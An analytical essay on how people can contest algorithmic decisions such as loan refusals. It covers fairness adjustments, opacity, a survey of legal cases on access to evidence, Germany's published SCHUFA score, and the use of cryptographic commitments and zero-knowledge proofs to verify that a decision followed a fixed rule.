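The clearest recent evidence comes from software that predicts which students will drop out. Colleges often buy this software under contracts that stop them from changing the model, so they can do little about unfairness except adjust the model's outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on records from a public college in Ontario. They used their own model and simulated the limits a vendor's contract would impose.

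One adjustment was meant to identify successful students at nearly equal rates regardless of gender. It did so by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who struggled, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Advisers contact only the students the software flags, so these students would not have been contacted, and they could hardly appeal against being left off a list they didn't know existed.

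Two other adjustments were meant to favour a disadvantaged group, and the researchers' versions took this to be the smallest group. That rule wrongly selected international students, even though the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the two adjustments changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap it was supposed to close. It also raised the share of struggling international students whom the software missed from 56% to 77%.

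McConvey and colleagues studied one college and simulated the contract, so their figures may not hold elsewhere. Metrics are still useful, since they needed error rates to discover the problem. *Fair Enough?* (2023) sensibly treats statistical measures as tools for deeper inquiry, but not as enough by themselves to settle whether a system discriminates unjustly. The loan applicant would need the 13-point gap in final approvals to show that her refusal was part of a pattern.

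### Three more traps

The *portability trap* is failing to see that a system designed for one setting may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues recall the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French-designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share and pay for electricity. A tool that suits one court district may likewise not suit the next. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the medical example of a widely used sepsis warning system that missed 67% of patients with the condition when outside researchers tested it. When someone objects to a system that has been moved to a new setting, the institution can point to a fairness test that the system passed on other people in another place. To respond, the person objecting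 would need local results, which the seller may never have collected.

The *ripple effect trap* is failing to understand how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. A risk score at sentencing measures how likely someone is to reoffend, but punishment has other purposes too, including rehabilitation and deterrence. Selbst and colleagues warn that judges may come to favour the purpose that the score relates to. A judge may then focus on how dangerous a defendant is, even when the defendant has good evidence that he can be rehabilitated. Similarly, a bank officer who used to ask applicants about late payments may stop asking once a score arrives, so an applicant loses the chance to explain them before any formal appeal begins.

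The *solutionism trap* is failing to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. For example, a court that released everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default would not need to score them. Liu and colleagues cite research in Wisconsin which found that information about schools and districts could be used to direct help to potential dropouts just as effectively as individual risk scores. The trap also limits appeals. If people can only use an appeal form to explain what is wrong with a score, they cannot raise the more basic objection that nobody should have computed one.

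### Drawing a wider boundary

Selbst and colleagues propose drawing the system's boundary to include people and institutions. They suggest including at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation, a regulation or something a person might do, and they want designers to state which parts a fairness claim covers. They also recommend that designers work through the traps in reverse, first asking whether to build anything.

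One proposal for pretrial risk tools is to combine an interpretable model with a formal process in which a defence attorney can contest the result before the judge, for example by pointing to errors in the data or to the client's individual situation. The model helps the attorney see what to contest, but only the formal process requires anyone to consider the objection. A bank that followed this advice would treat its loan officers and appeals desk as parts of the system and report how many refusals they reversed along with its figures on the model.

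A tester could object that including people such as loan officers makes the system too big to test. She can run a model on 10,000 files in an afternoon and get the same answers the next day, but loan officers learn, tire and leave, so a test of their behavior may soon be out of date. Selbst and colleagues concede part of this, calling design for every social contingency "an overwhelming and impossible task" and accepting that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask for at least one social element, which keeps the task manageable, but a bank could meet that minimum by including the loan officers and leaving out the appeals desk.

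*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise way to choose what to examine. It accepts that every large organisation needs abstraction, and looks for cases where abstraction leaves out something critical. It splits the sociotechnical frame into three: the *operational* frame covers the people who use the system, the *organisational* frame covers management and complaints procedures, and the *institutional* frame covers laws and norms. For each frame, an analyst asks what the designers left out, how their picture differs from the place where people will use the system, and what could go wrong as a result.

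The researchers applied this method to a Dutch public employment agency's tender for software to match jobseekers with work. The tender documents covered privacy and security in detail, but set no standard for the quality of the matches and did not mention discrimination law. They also included no way for jobseekers to complain. The agency may have a general complaints procedure, and nobody had yet built the software, so the analysis identifies risks rather than actual harm. The researchers found these gaps by reading six documents, which suggests that examining more than the model need not take much work.

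Measuring how people respond to scores takes more work than examining the model alone. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable by dividing it into steps. In the applicant's case, the *score* is 0.73, the *assessment* is the label "below threshold", the *decision* is the refusal and the *outcome* is whether a borrower defaults. The *policy change* is the bank's choice to introduce scores. A researcher can then study one link between steps at a time, for instance by showing officers the score for a random half of applications and comparing their decisions with and without it.

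Each method has limits. A bank that compares its results from before and after it introduced scores may learn whether to keep them, but not which step to fix. Comparing applicants just above and just below 0.80 shows how the threshold affects them, but doesn't show much about an applicant who scored 0.73. Experiments can also alter the behaviour they measure. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who respond more to recommendations when more of their cases include them, so a trial that showed officers scores for half the applications could underestimate the effect of showing scores for all of them. Experiments can also be slow. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, took several years.

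The objection is therefore much stronger against promises to certify a whole institution as fair than against checks on whether an applicant can appeal. An examiner can quickly find out whether the bank has an appeals desk, whether its staff can see the applicant's file and whether they are allowed to reverse a refusal. An appeal can't succeed if the bank has no one to hear it, though none of these studies tests whether such checks lead to more successful appeals.

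An examination that looks beyond the model must still include the model. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar argue in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* that courts seldom examine a technology's design unless a legal question directly concerns it, even though design choices affect other cases. A court could find that the bank gave the applicant a proper hearing without asking what the officer was able to see. If the officer saw only the number 0.73, neither the officer nor the applicant could have discovered that the car loan was the reason for it.

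## How does an opaque score block a challenge?

A loan officer who sees only the number 0.73 may be unable to learn more. The supplier may keep the formula secret, the officer may lack the training to read it, or the model may be too complicated for anyone to explain the score. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Someone challenging a decision may also be blocked because the bank did not keep the records, or because it bought the score from a company whose methods it does not know.

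### Where opacity comes from

Secrecy is the simplest of these obstacles to remove, since the supplier only has to disclose what it already knows. But publishing the code would do little for an applicant who cannot read it. She would need an expert, and few people would pay for one to dispute a decision about a small loan.

Even experts can fail to understand a complex model. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) points out that neither the developer nor the operator of a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, knows in advance how it will treat an unfamiliar case. Even a model made of readable rules can be hard to follow if it combines hundreds of them. But some challenges don't require an expert to understand how the model works. For example, an expert can correct the applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 35% to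 20%, run the model again and see whether the applicant's score rises above 0.80.

Nobody can run that test if the bank replaced the model after refusing her and kept no copy of the old one. Stewart proposes that a reviewer should then presume in her favour. The idea comes from the legal doctrine of spoliation, under which a court may assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Without a rule like this, deleting records would help protect a bank from appeals.

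The organisations in a supply chain each hold only part of the knowledge needed to explain a score. Zerilli and colleagues observe that public agencies often buy decision software at arm's length and treat the purchase as routine, needing no minister's approval. The agency may then owe people reasons that it does not have. In the applicant's case, the car lender may have reported the loan to a credit bureau, which passed the entry to the bank, while another company built the model. The bank's appeals officer could truthfully tell her that he doesn't know how any of these companies arrived at its figures. Even the company that built the model may have nobody who understands all of it, because many engineers worked on it and some have left.

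### The argument and its premises

The case against opaque scores can be set out in four premises and a conclusion, where the operator is the organisation that runs the system:

1. To overturn a wrong decision, a person must allege a specific error.
2. She must support the allegation with evidence.
3. The operator holds the evidence.
4. Opacity keeps the evidence from her.
5. Therefore, wrong decisions stand.

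The first premise is usually true, because a reviewer can do little if an applicant writes only that a score is unfair. But an officer who considers the whole application afresh may reach a different answer without anyone finding the error. Public pressure can also get decisions reversed. In 2021, after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, California reversed an anti-fraud system's mass lockouts of benefit claimants. According to Stewart, the claimants won without getting evidence about how the system worked.

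Whether the second premise holds depends on who has to prove what. Huang and Grote place the burden of finding an error on the person who contests the decision, but a law or a bank's policy could place it elsewhere. For example, either could require the bank to confirm or remove an entry that the applicant disputes in her file.

An objection to the third premise is that people often correct false records without seeing any model. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records. The applicant may have the best evidence about the car loan, a letter from the lender confirming that she has paid it off.

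Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after recording her debt-to-income ratio as 35%, when it is actually 20%. If the refusal letter mentions only a high ratio, she may conclude that this bank considers 20% high, and not realize that she needs to send proof of her ratio. If the letter gave the 35% figure, she would see the mistake at once. Even if the bank corrects the entry, she won't know whether the mistake cost her the loan unless the bank runs the model again. Her corrected score might be 0.78, and the bank might still refuse her. She can prove her real ratio, but the bank holds the evidence of which figure it used and how that affected the decision.

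In disputes about the model or the threshold, the operator has much more of the evidence. Stewart describes a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results across many applicants to show that hiring software was filtering out older ones. No single applicant could have made that comparison. Some evidence doesn't exist anywhere, such as whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

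Courts can weaken the fourth premise by ordering disclosure. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. But discovery starts only after someone has sued, takes months or years, and in practice requires a lawyer. Someone refused a loan of a few thousand dollars would probably spend more on the lawsuit than the loan was worth. The premise therefore holds for most small disputes, even where the law gives people strong rights to evidence.

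The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the premises show only that the affected person cannot overturn a wrong decision herself. Someone else might find the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found one in the health software because they had the data, and the manufacturer then changed the model. Such a correction depends on an outsider with access choosing to look, and it may come too late for people the software has already passed over.

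### What happened in 168 cases

If the argument is right, people who get evidence should win more often than people who do not. Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions, including lawsuits, regulators' enforcement actions and formal complaints. The cases cover employment, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms.

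Stewart sorted the cases by whether the main obstacle was a lack of reasons, evidence, a forum, standards for success or a remedy. Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 cases, while a lack of reasons accounted for only 7%. Stewart uses "opacity" only for a lack of reasons. Burrell's broader use also covers cases where a person receives reasons but cannot see how the operator produced her score. People who never learn why they were refused may rarely sue, so Stewart's figures do not show how common each obstacle is outside court.

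Outcomes differed sharply with how much evidence people obtained. Full access means having the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, while partial access means having only outputs or general patterns.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challenges succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases with some access, compared with 1 of the 11 without. Explanations made little difference. Among cases with access, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four cases with detailed explanations but no access failed.

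All six failures with full access were cases against online platforms such as Facebook and Grindr. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. On this account, a challenger needs both evidence and a claim that the law recognises. A well-evidenced complaint that 0.80 is too strict could still fail because the law doesn't recognise it.

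Stewart warns that the difference in success rates almost certainly reflects how cases reach court and does not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. Others obtain evidence, find nothing wrong and drop their claims, which raises the success rate among those who continue. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong.

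Resources also matter. Government agencies brought 34 of the resolved cases and had access to evidence in every one. It is fairer to compare only people who had a private lawyer or represented themselves. Of these, 17 of the 23 with access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 9 without it. The six cases that failed despite access were the platform cases. This comparison still cannot separate the effect of evidence from the strength of the claim.

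Stewart's classification of the cases creates a further problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they could say only that the system was biased. Vague claims are more likely to fail for other reasons, so this rule builds part of the link between access and success into the data.

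Stewart was also the only person who coded the cases. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access for 47, which shows that Stewart applied the rules consistently, but not that another researcher would have agreed. Much may depend on such judgements. Stewart's discussion treats losing claims involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the list of cases records all three as having no access. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in the main results, 13 in other tables and 14 in the list. Whichever number is used, only one of these cases succeeded, but the group is too small for its exact success rate to mean much.

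Several of the failures had little to do with evidence. Three claims by Uber and Lyft drivers failed because the drivers had to use private arbitration, and the Federal Trade Commission took no action on two complaints. In such cases, the lack of access may have resulted from an early defeat rather than caused it. In the platform cases, the doubt is whether the plaintiffs had full access. *Twitter v. Taamneh* reached the Supreme Court on a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiffs could use discovery to obtain Twitter's internal records, so it is hard to see how they did. The Court also decided the case under the Anti-Terrorism Act, without ruling on Section 230.

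Stewart also defined "success" broadly, counting any settlement of at least $50,000, although a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial without conceding a mistake. Some of the successes did not concern a wrong score, such as a $25 million case over hidden fees at the delivery company Grubhub. The survey is good evidence that people who win usually have some information about how a system behaved, but much weaker evidence of how many more refused applicants would win if banks disclosed their files.

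### Human decisions are opaque too

Nobody can inspect the hunch behind a loan officer's refusal. Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often invent reasons after the fact and are mistaken about their own motives. A judge may decide what result is fair and then search for precedents to justify it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a judge's view of a witness's credibility. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues which suggests that people demand more explanation of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

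Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation. They think an explanation of an algorithm's decision should resemble the reasons a person would give, for instance by listing the main factors and how much each counted. They also want the standard of scrutiny to depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They offer this standard in response to the point that one algorithm can affect millions of people, noting that a supreme court's rulings can too. By that standard, a score that determines thousands of loans would deserve close scrutiny.

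Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if this is so, the concern that AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because both kinds of decision may be too opaque. If nobody can check a loan officer's hunch, that may be a reason to require more transparency from loan officers.

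A stronger reply is that the double standard is justified. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. Explaining this as we might explain a person's mistake, by saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, would leave out the reliance on one sensor, which engineers would need to know about to prevent another crash. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can inspect and redesign software far more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. If an algorithm can easily be made more transparent than a person, they see a default reason to do it.

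Checking the decision matters more to the applicant than understanding who or what made it. She could ask a loan officer which debts he had counted, and in a lawsuit her lawyer could question him under oath. From the list of factors that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, she would learn that her debt-to-income ratio counted heavily against her, but not that the bank had recorded it as 35%. However, an officer who disliked her may leave no record, while a score leaves inputs and a formula that someone could check. The double-standard objection therefore applies to a demand to understand every weight in a model, but not to a request to see the file and rerun the model.

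### Gaming and trade secrets

Institutions also have reasons to keep their methods secret. In *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, De Laat (2018) considers several objections to full transparency, including that publishing datasets could compromise privacy, that companies could lose their competitive edge, and that people could game a system once they know how it works. De Laat concludes that, at least for now, full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies, and that extending it to the public is normally inadvisable.

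The harm from gaming depends on what the score measures. A bank loses nothing if it reveals that it rewards people for paying on time and more of them then do so. But if it reveals that it rewards people for having a landline telephone, applicants can install one without becoming any more likely to repay. A score that people can game easily probably relies on a weak proxy. Fraud detection is a harder case, because the people most eager to learn the rule want to break it undetected. For such systems, Stewart would give access to licensed representatives instead of the affected people.

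Contesting a past decision also takes much less information than gaming the system. Showing the applicant the entry for her car loan gives her little to exploit. Stewart would go further and let people test up to 50 altered versions of their applications. For a model with 10 to 50 features, Stewart calculates that this would reveal less than 1% of the possible combinations. As a precedent, Stewart cites fair housing tests in the United States. Since 1968, pairs of testers who differ only in a characteristic such as race have applied for the same homes, and this has not led to the feared gaming.

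That calculation offers limited reassurance, because an applicant can cheat without reconstructing the whole model. She needs only one false answer that raises her score from 0.73 to 0.80, and 50 queries might be enough to find it. The bank's best protection is to verify the answers that matter, such as her income, which it should do anyway.

Trade secrecy is also only a limited reason to withhold information. A supplier that has spent years on a model has good reason to stop competitors from copying it, but the applicant could pursue most of her possible objections with her file, a rerun of her score and figures on past borrowers, without seeing the formula. If a dispute depends on the formula, an independent examiner could inspect it in confidence, or the supplier could in some cases use cryptography to prove facts about the model without revealing it. Courts differ on when a supplier must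 disclose more.

A recent change in Germany offers a partial test of both objections. In March 2026 SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026). The score uses twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points. PwC Legal gives the points for one criterion, payment disruptions such as defaults or debt collection. A person with no disruptions receives 264 points. Someone who has resolved one receives 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two years. A borrower who settled a debt 14 months ago and received only 100 points could therefore identify a 35-point error.

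SCHUFA evidently decided that it could publish one formula and stay in business, though it is too early to know whether borrowers will game it. Publication has not ended complaints. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), examined cases from its members' advice centres between March and May and found people whose scores had fallen markedly under the new system although their behaviour had not changed. They can now see where they lost points, but they cannot tell from the table of points whether the new score is more accurate than the old one.

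Companies also use scores other than the published one. SCHUFA has said that about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new one, and that it expects about half of all customers to be using it by the end of 2026. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found further models alongside it, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA has rejected the criticism that it is less transparent than it claims (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). But a person refused a mortgage could check every point of her published score and find no mistake, because the lender had used a different score.

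## Can a decision be checked without publishing the code?

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. People who have the code may still be unable to tell how a system reached a decision. Publishing a rule also does not prove that anyone applied it, since a mortgage lender could publish one scoring formula and use another. But an operator can use cryptography to prove some facts about a decision while keeping the rule secret.

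### Why the code is not enough

Even experts miss simple mistakes when they examine a program without running it, a method called static analysis. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error missed it too. A machine learning system's code contains even less of what a reader needs. A bank's code might contain only the procedure for fitting a formula to data on past borrowers, while the weight the formula gives to a debt-to-income ratio is stored in a separate file.

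Dynamic testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs, usually can't cover every possible input. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion ways, so a tester who tried a million of them would leave over 99.9% untried. Software can also be written to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's engine software was in order to pass emissions checks. Logs of what a program did are useful, but whoever controls the computer can usually rewrite them.

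Checking also has a mathematical limit, which goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever refuse an applicant. A programmer could then write a lending program that runs the checker on its own code, approves everyone if the checker predicts a refusal, and refuses everyone if it predicts none. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

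The theorem matters less for credit scoring because it only rules out a checker that works on every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, and a scoring formula with a fixed list of inputs is far simpler than the programs on which a general checker would fail. Kroll and colleagues conclude that operators should design software from the start so that others can prove facts about it.

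For some systems, even full disclosure is not enough to check a decision. If a program picks winners at random, its operator can run it repeatedly until a friend wins, then publish the code, the data and the result of that last run, and everything will look correct. Other systems revise their own rule after every decision, so the disclosed rule is out of date by the time anyone reads it.

### One rule for everyone, fixed in advance

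The standard that Kroll and colleagues want operators to prove first is *procedural regularity*, which means that every decision was made under the same rule, fixed in advance. It has four parts:

- The operator used the same rule for each decision.
- It settled and reliably recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
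- Nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled any random inputs.

The second condition is there because a general rule can single out one person. A tax authority that gave extra weight to one combination of postcode, gender and birth month might in practice be selecting a particular person for an audit.

The standard deliberately requires only that a bank fix its rule beforehand and apply it without exception. A bank that refused everyone born on a Tuesday could meet it. But stronger claims depend on this standard, because proving that a model ignores gender is pointless if the bank may have used a different model.

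One tool for meeting the standard is *software verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property whatever its input. A bank could prove that its software never approves anyone whose score is below the threshold. Researchers have verified an operating system's core, and the aviation industry also uses the method. However, such a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, so a program that carries out an unlawful specification will pass.

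### Sealing a rule and calculating with it

A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a document m, the bank picks a random number r, which serves as the key, and computes

c = COM(m, r).

It then publishes c, perhaps in a newspaper. Nobody can work out m from c, and the bank cannot find a different document that fits the same c. If a court later orders the bank to reveal m and r, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the document has not changed since c was published. A dishonest bank could commit to a meaningless document or refuse to reveal the key. The court would then know that the bank had misbehaved, though not how, and could presume that the missing document was unfavorable to the bank, much as Stewart proposes for lost records.

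A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about sealed information without revealing anything else about it. Cryptographers first described such proofs in 1985. A person could use one to prove that she is an adult without giving her birthday. This sounds impossible, but the basic trick is short. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe commitments of the form

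COM(m, r) = gᵐ · hʳ,

where g and h are public numbers and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose the bank seals the loan applicant's two monthly payments, the $500 she really owes and the $375 for the car loan she has paid off. Anyone can multiply the two commitments:

(g⁵⁰⁰ · hʳ¹) × (g³⁷⁵ · hʳ²) = g⁸⁷⁵ · hʳ¹⁺ʳ².

The product is a commitment to the total, $875. The bank can open it by revealing 875 and the sum of the two keys, which lets an auditor confirm the total without learning either payment. A full proof combines many steps of this kind, since any program can be built from repetitions of one simple operation. The security of these schemes depends on mathematical conjectures, so an operator should be ready to replace a scheme if someone finds a weakness in it.

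### A lottery that anyone can check

Checking random choices requires a further tool, which Kroll and colleagues illustrated in 2017 with the US Diversity Visa Lottery. The State Department then used the lottery to grant 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants. Software sorted applicants into six regional groups, put each group in random order and took the required number from the top. The 2012 lottery at first gave incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspected favouritism, and winners could face reprisals at home from people who saw a visa as a sign of secret work for the United States.

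Publishing the code would not have settled these suspicions. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Applicants also did not want the department to publish their names.

The proposed remedy is to start from a *seed*, a short random number from which the software computes all the others by a fixed formula. The same seed always gives the same order, so an auditor can replay the draw. The seed should combine numbers from several sources. Suppose the department seals a 4 in advance, a public ceremony produces a 9 and an applicant supplies a 5. They add up to 18, and the last digit, 8, is the seed. (A real seed would be much longer.) Nobody can steer the result if at least one of the three numbers is truly random and nobody can choose a number after seeing the others. The precaution is warranted because an employee of an American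 lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the winning numbers, and used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets.

The department would also publish commitments to its software and to the applicants' data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the announced results follow from them. It could still add invented applicants to the list and give any place they won to someone it favoured. Kroll and colleagues concede that it's harder to prove that every entry belongs to a real person, and suggest borrowing methods from research on secure voting.

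A similar problem can arise at banks, because training a model often involves random choices. A bank could train fifty models on the same data and keep whichever it liked best, unless it had committed to a random seed beforehand.

### The loan refusal, with a proof

Let R be the bank's rule, its model together with the 0.80 threshold. As before, x̃ is the set of features in the bank's file on the applicant, including the false debt-to-income ratio of 35%.

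1. Before applications open, the bank seals its rule and publishes the commitment A = COM(R, r₁).
2. When she applies, the bank seals the data it holds about her: B = COM(x̃, r₂).
3. It applies the rule, which gives R(x̃) = (0.73, refuse), and seals that result: C = COM((0.73, refuse), r₃).
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, π, that the rule sealed in A, applied to the data sealed in B, gives the result sealed in C.
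5. It sends her B, C and π, along with her file, her result and the keys r₂ and r₃. It keeps R and r₁ secret.
6. Using free software, she checks that B and C contain what the bank sent her, that A is the commitment it published, and that π is valid.

The three commitments and the proof come from Kroll and colleagues. They would let the bank keep B and C sealed from the public, but the applicant should receive the keys to both, because she most needs to see the 35% entry.

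She now knows that the bank fixed its rule before she applied and that the refusal follows from that rule and her file. To know that other people faced the same rule, she needs the bank to enter every decision in a public log, where anyone can confirm that the commitment A never changes. Otherwise the bank could publish one commitment for favoured customers and another for everybody else. The log would also expose exceptions made by loan officers. An officer who approved a man with a score of 0.73 could not attach a valid proof to the approval, because his score requires a refusal under the committed rule.

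### What she could still dispute

The proof fully answers only the last of the five disputes she might have with the bank.

| What she disputes | What the proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The data about her | The bank used a ratio of 35% | Whether 35% is true |
| The quantity the model predicts | Nothing | Whether a late payment is a good proxy for poor creditworthiness |
| The model | The bank used the model it had sealed | Whether that model misjudges people like her |
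| The threshold | The bank chose 0.80 before she applied | Whether 0.80 is justified |
| Whether the bank followed its stated rule | The rule gives this result | Nothing about her own refusal |

The refusal caused by the paid-off car loan would pass every check. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof based on false data is meaningless for the legal question, whether the data is false through error or cheating. But once the applicant had shown that her true ratio is 20%, the commitments would help her. The bank could run the sealed rule on the corrected file and prove the new result against the same A. It could not switch to a harsher model undetected, and she would learn whether the false entry had caused the refusal.

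A proof that a system applied its formula correctly can't show whether the formula relies on a bad proxy. The health software that used spending to measure illness applied its formula correctly, so a hospital could have attached a valid proof to every score that understated a Black patient's needs. A bank could seal its definition of repayment along with its model, which would stop it from changing the definition later. But checking whether that definition captures creditworthiness requires evidence about borrowers that no calculation on the bank's own files can supply.

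Kroll and colleagues note that a bank could also prove that a score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed, or that the scoring rule never uses race. They add that ignoring race does not make a rule fair, since a postcode can stand in for race. Machine learning makes such proofs harder to plan because nobody writes the rule by hand, so someone has to decide in advance which property the finished rule should have.

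*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for language models, suggests how a regulator could test for such a property. An auditor chooses a measure, such as the difference in a model's errors between two groups. The developer seals the model before the auditor reveals the test cases, so it cannot tune the model to the test. The developer must then prove how the sealed model performs on those cases. Similarly, once a bank had sealed its model, a regulator could send it the records of 1,000 past borrowers with short credit histories and require a proof of how often the model misjudged them.

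The proof may even make it harder for her to contest the threshold. A bank that can show it treated everyone identically may think it has already answered her complaint that 0.80 is too strict, as a bank with a good fairness metric might. Kroll and colleagues don't intend this. They say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and they want courts and regulators to keep reviewing rules after the fact, with the power to open the commitments.

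### Proofs as evidence in court

Bamberger and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs in litigation, where one side often has to choose between revealing a secret and failing to prove its case. One of their examples is a program that New York City's medical examiner began using in criminal cases in 2011 to analyse mixtures of DNA. A state commission had approved the program, and courts relied on that approval. The examiner's office refused to show defence lawyers the code until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. A defence expert then found an undisclosed function that discarded data in some circumstances, and argued that someone must have added it after the approval.

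For a similar program that had a good reason to stay secret, Bamberger and colleagues would have the regulator digitally sign the version it approved. If the prosecution ran the program on DNA data D and got the result T, it would have to prove this statement:

There is a program P that the regulator signed, and P(D) = T.

The court and the defendant could check the proof without seeing P. The regulator would have to decide how precisely to specify P, which would determine whether fixing a bug or moving the program to a new computer requires new approval. In the New York case, unidentified employees in the medical examiner's office apparently made that decision.

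Such a proof would have shown whether the program in use was the approved one, but not what the hidden function did, which the expert found by reading the code. If the regulator had signed a version that already contained the function, every proof would have been valid, and the defence would have had less reason to look further. Bamberger and colleagues themselves say there was no good reason to keep this program secret. They also warn that limited disclosure can make mistakes harder to find, that a procedure fixed in advance is harder to correct, and that easy secrecy may tempt people to hide more than they need to.

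An outsider doesn't seem to need the code to check that an operator followed its rule, but may well need it to find a fault that nobody thought to test for.

Proofs suit disputes over precisely defined questions. If a company accuses a rival of stealing its customer list, the two companies can seal their lists and jointly prove how many names the lists share. If they disagree about whether their notes on customers are suspiciously similar, they must first agree on how to measure similarity. Laws often leave such terms undefined. Legislators may use a vague word because they cannot agree on a precise one or want to leave room for unforeseen cases. Kroll and colleagues worry that a programmer will then settle its meaning for everyone. They suggest that agencies work with developers to state which properties the software must have, so that someone can later prove whether it has them.

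### What proofs cost in 2026

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into proofs of how a developer trained a model, how well the model performs on a test, and how it produced a particular result. The loan applicant needs the last kind, called a proof of *inference*. Researchers have studied this kind the most, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025).

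Producing a proof takes far more work than producing the result. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of an existing system for language models on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model took 94.55 milliseconds to process 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into parts that run at the same time made proofs for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, up to 6.84 times faster. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports a speedup of up to six times over a general-purpose system.

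Proofs can also be produced for larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), an earlier system takes 388.3 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The lighter protocol the paper proposes takes milliseconds, but its proofs are larger and include some of the model's weights, which a bank guarding a trade secret might not accept. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that supports a model with 671 billion parameters. Its proof size and checking time stay constant however large the model is, which helps whoever checks the proof more than the company that has to produce it.

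Proving that a developer trained a model as claimed takes much longer. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. Their method avoids this by testing only the finished model. It takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations, not a complete audit.

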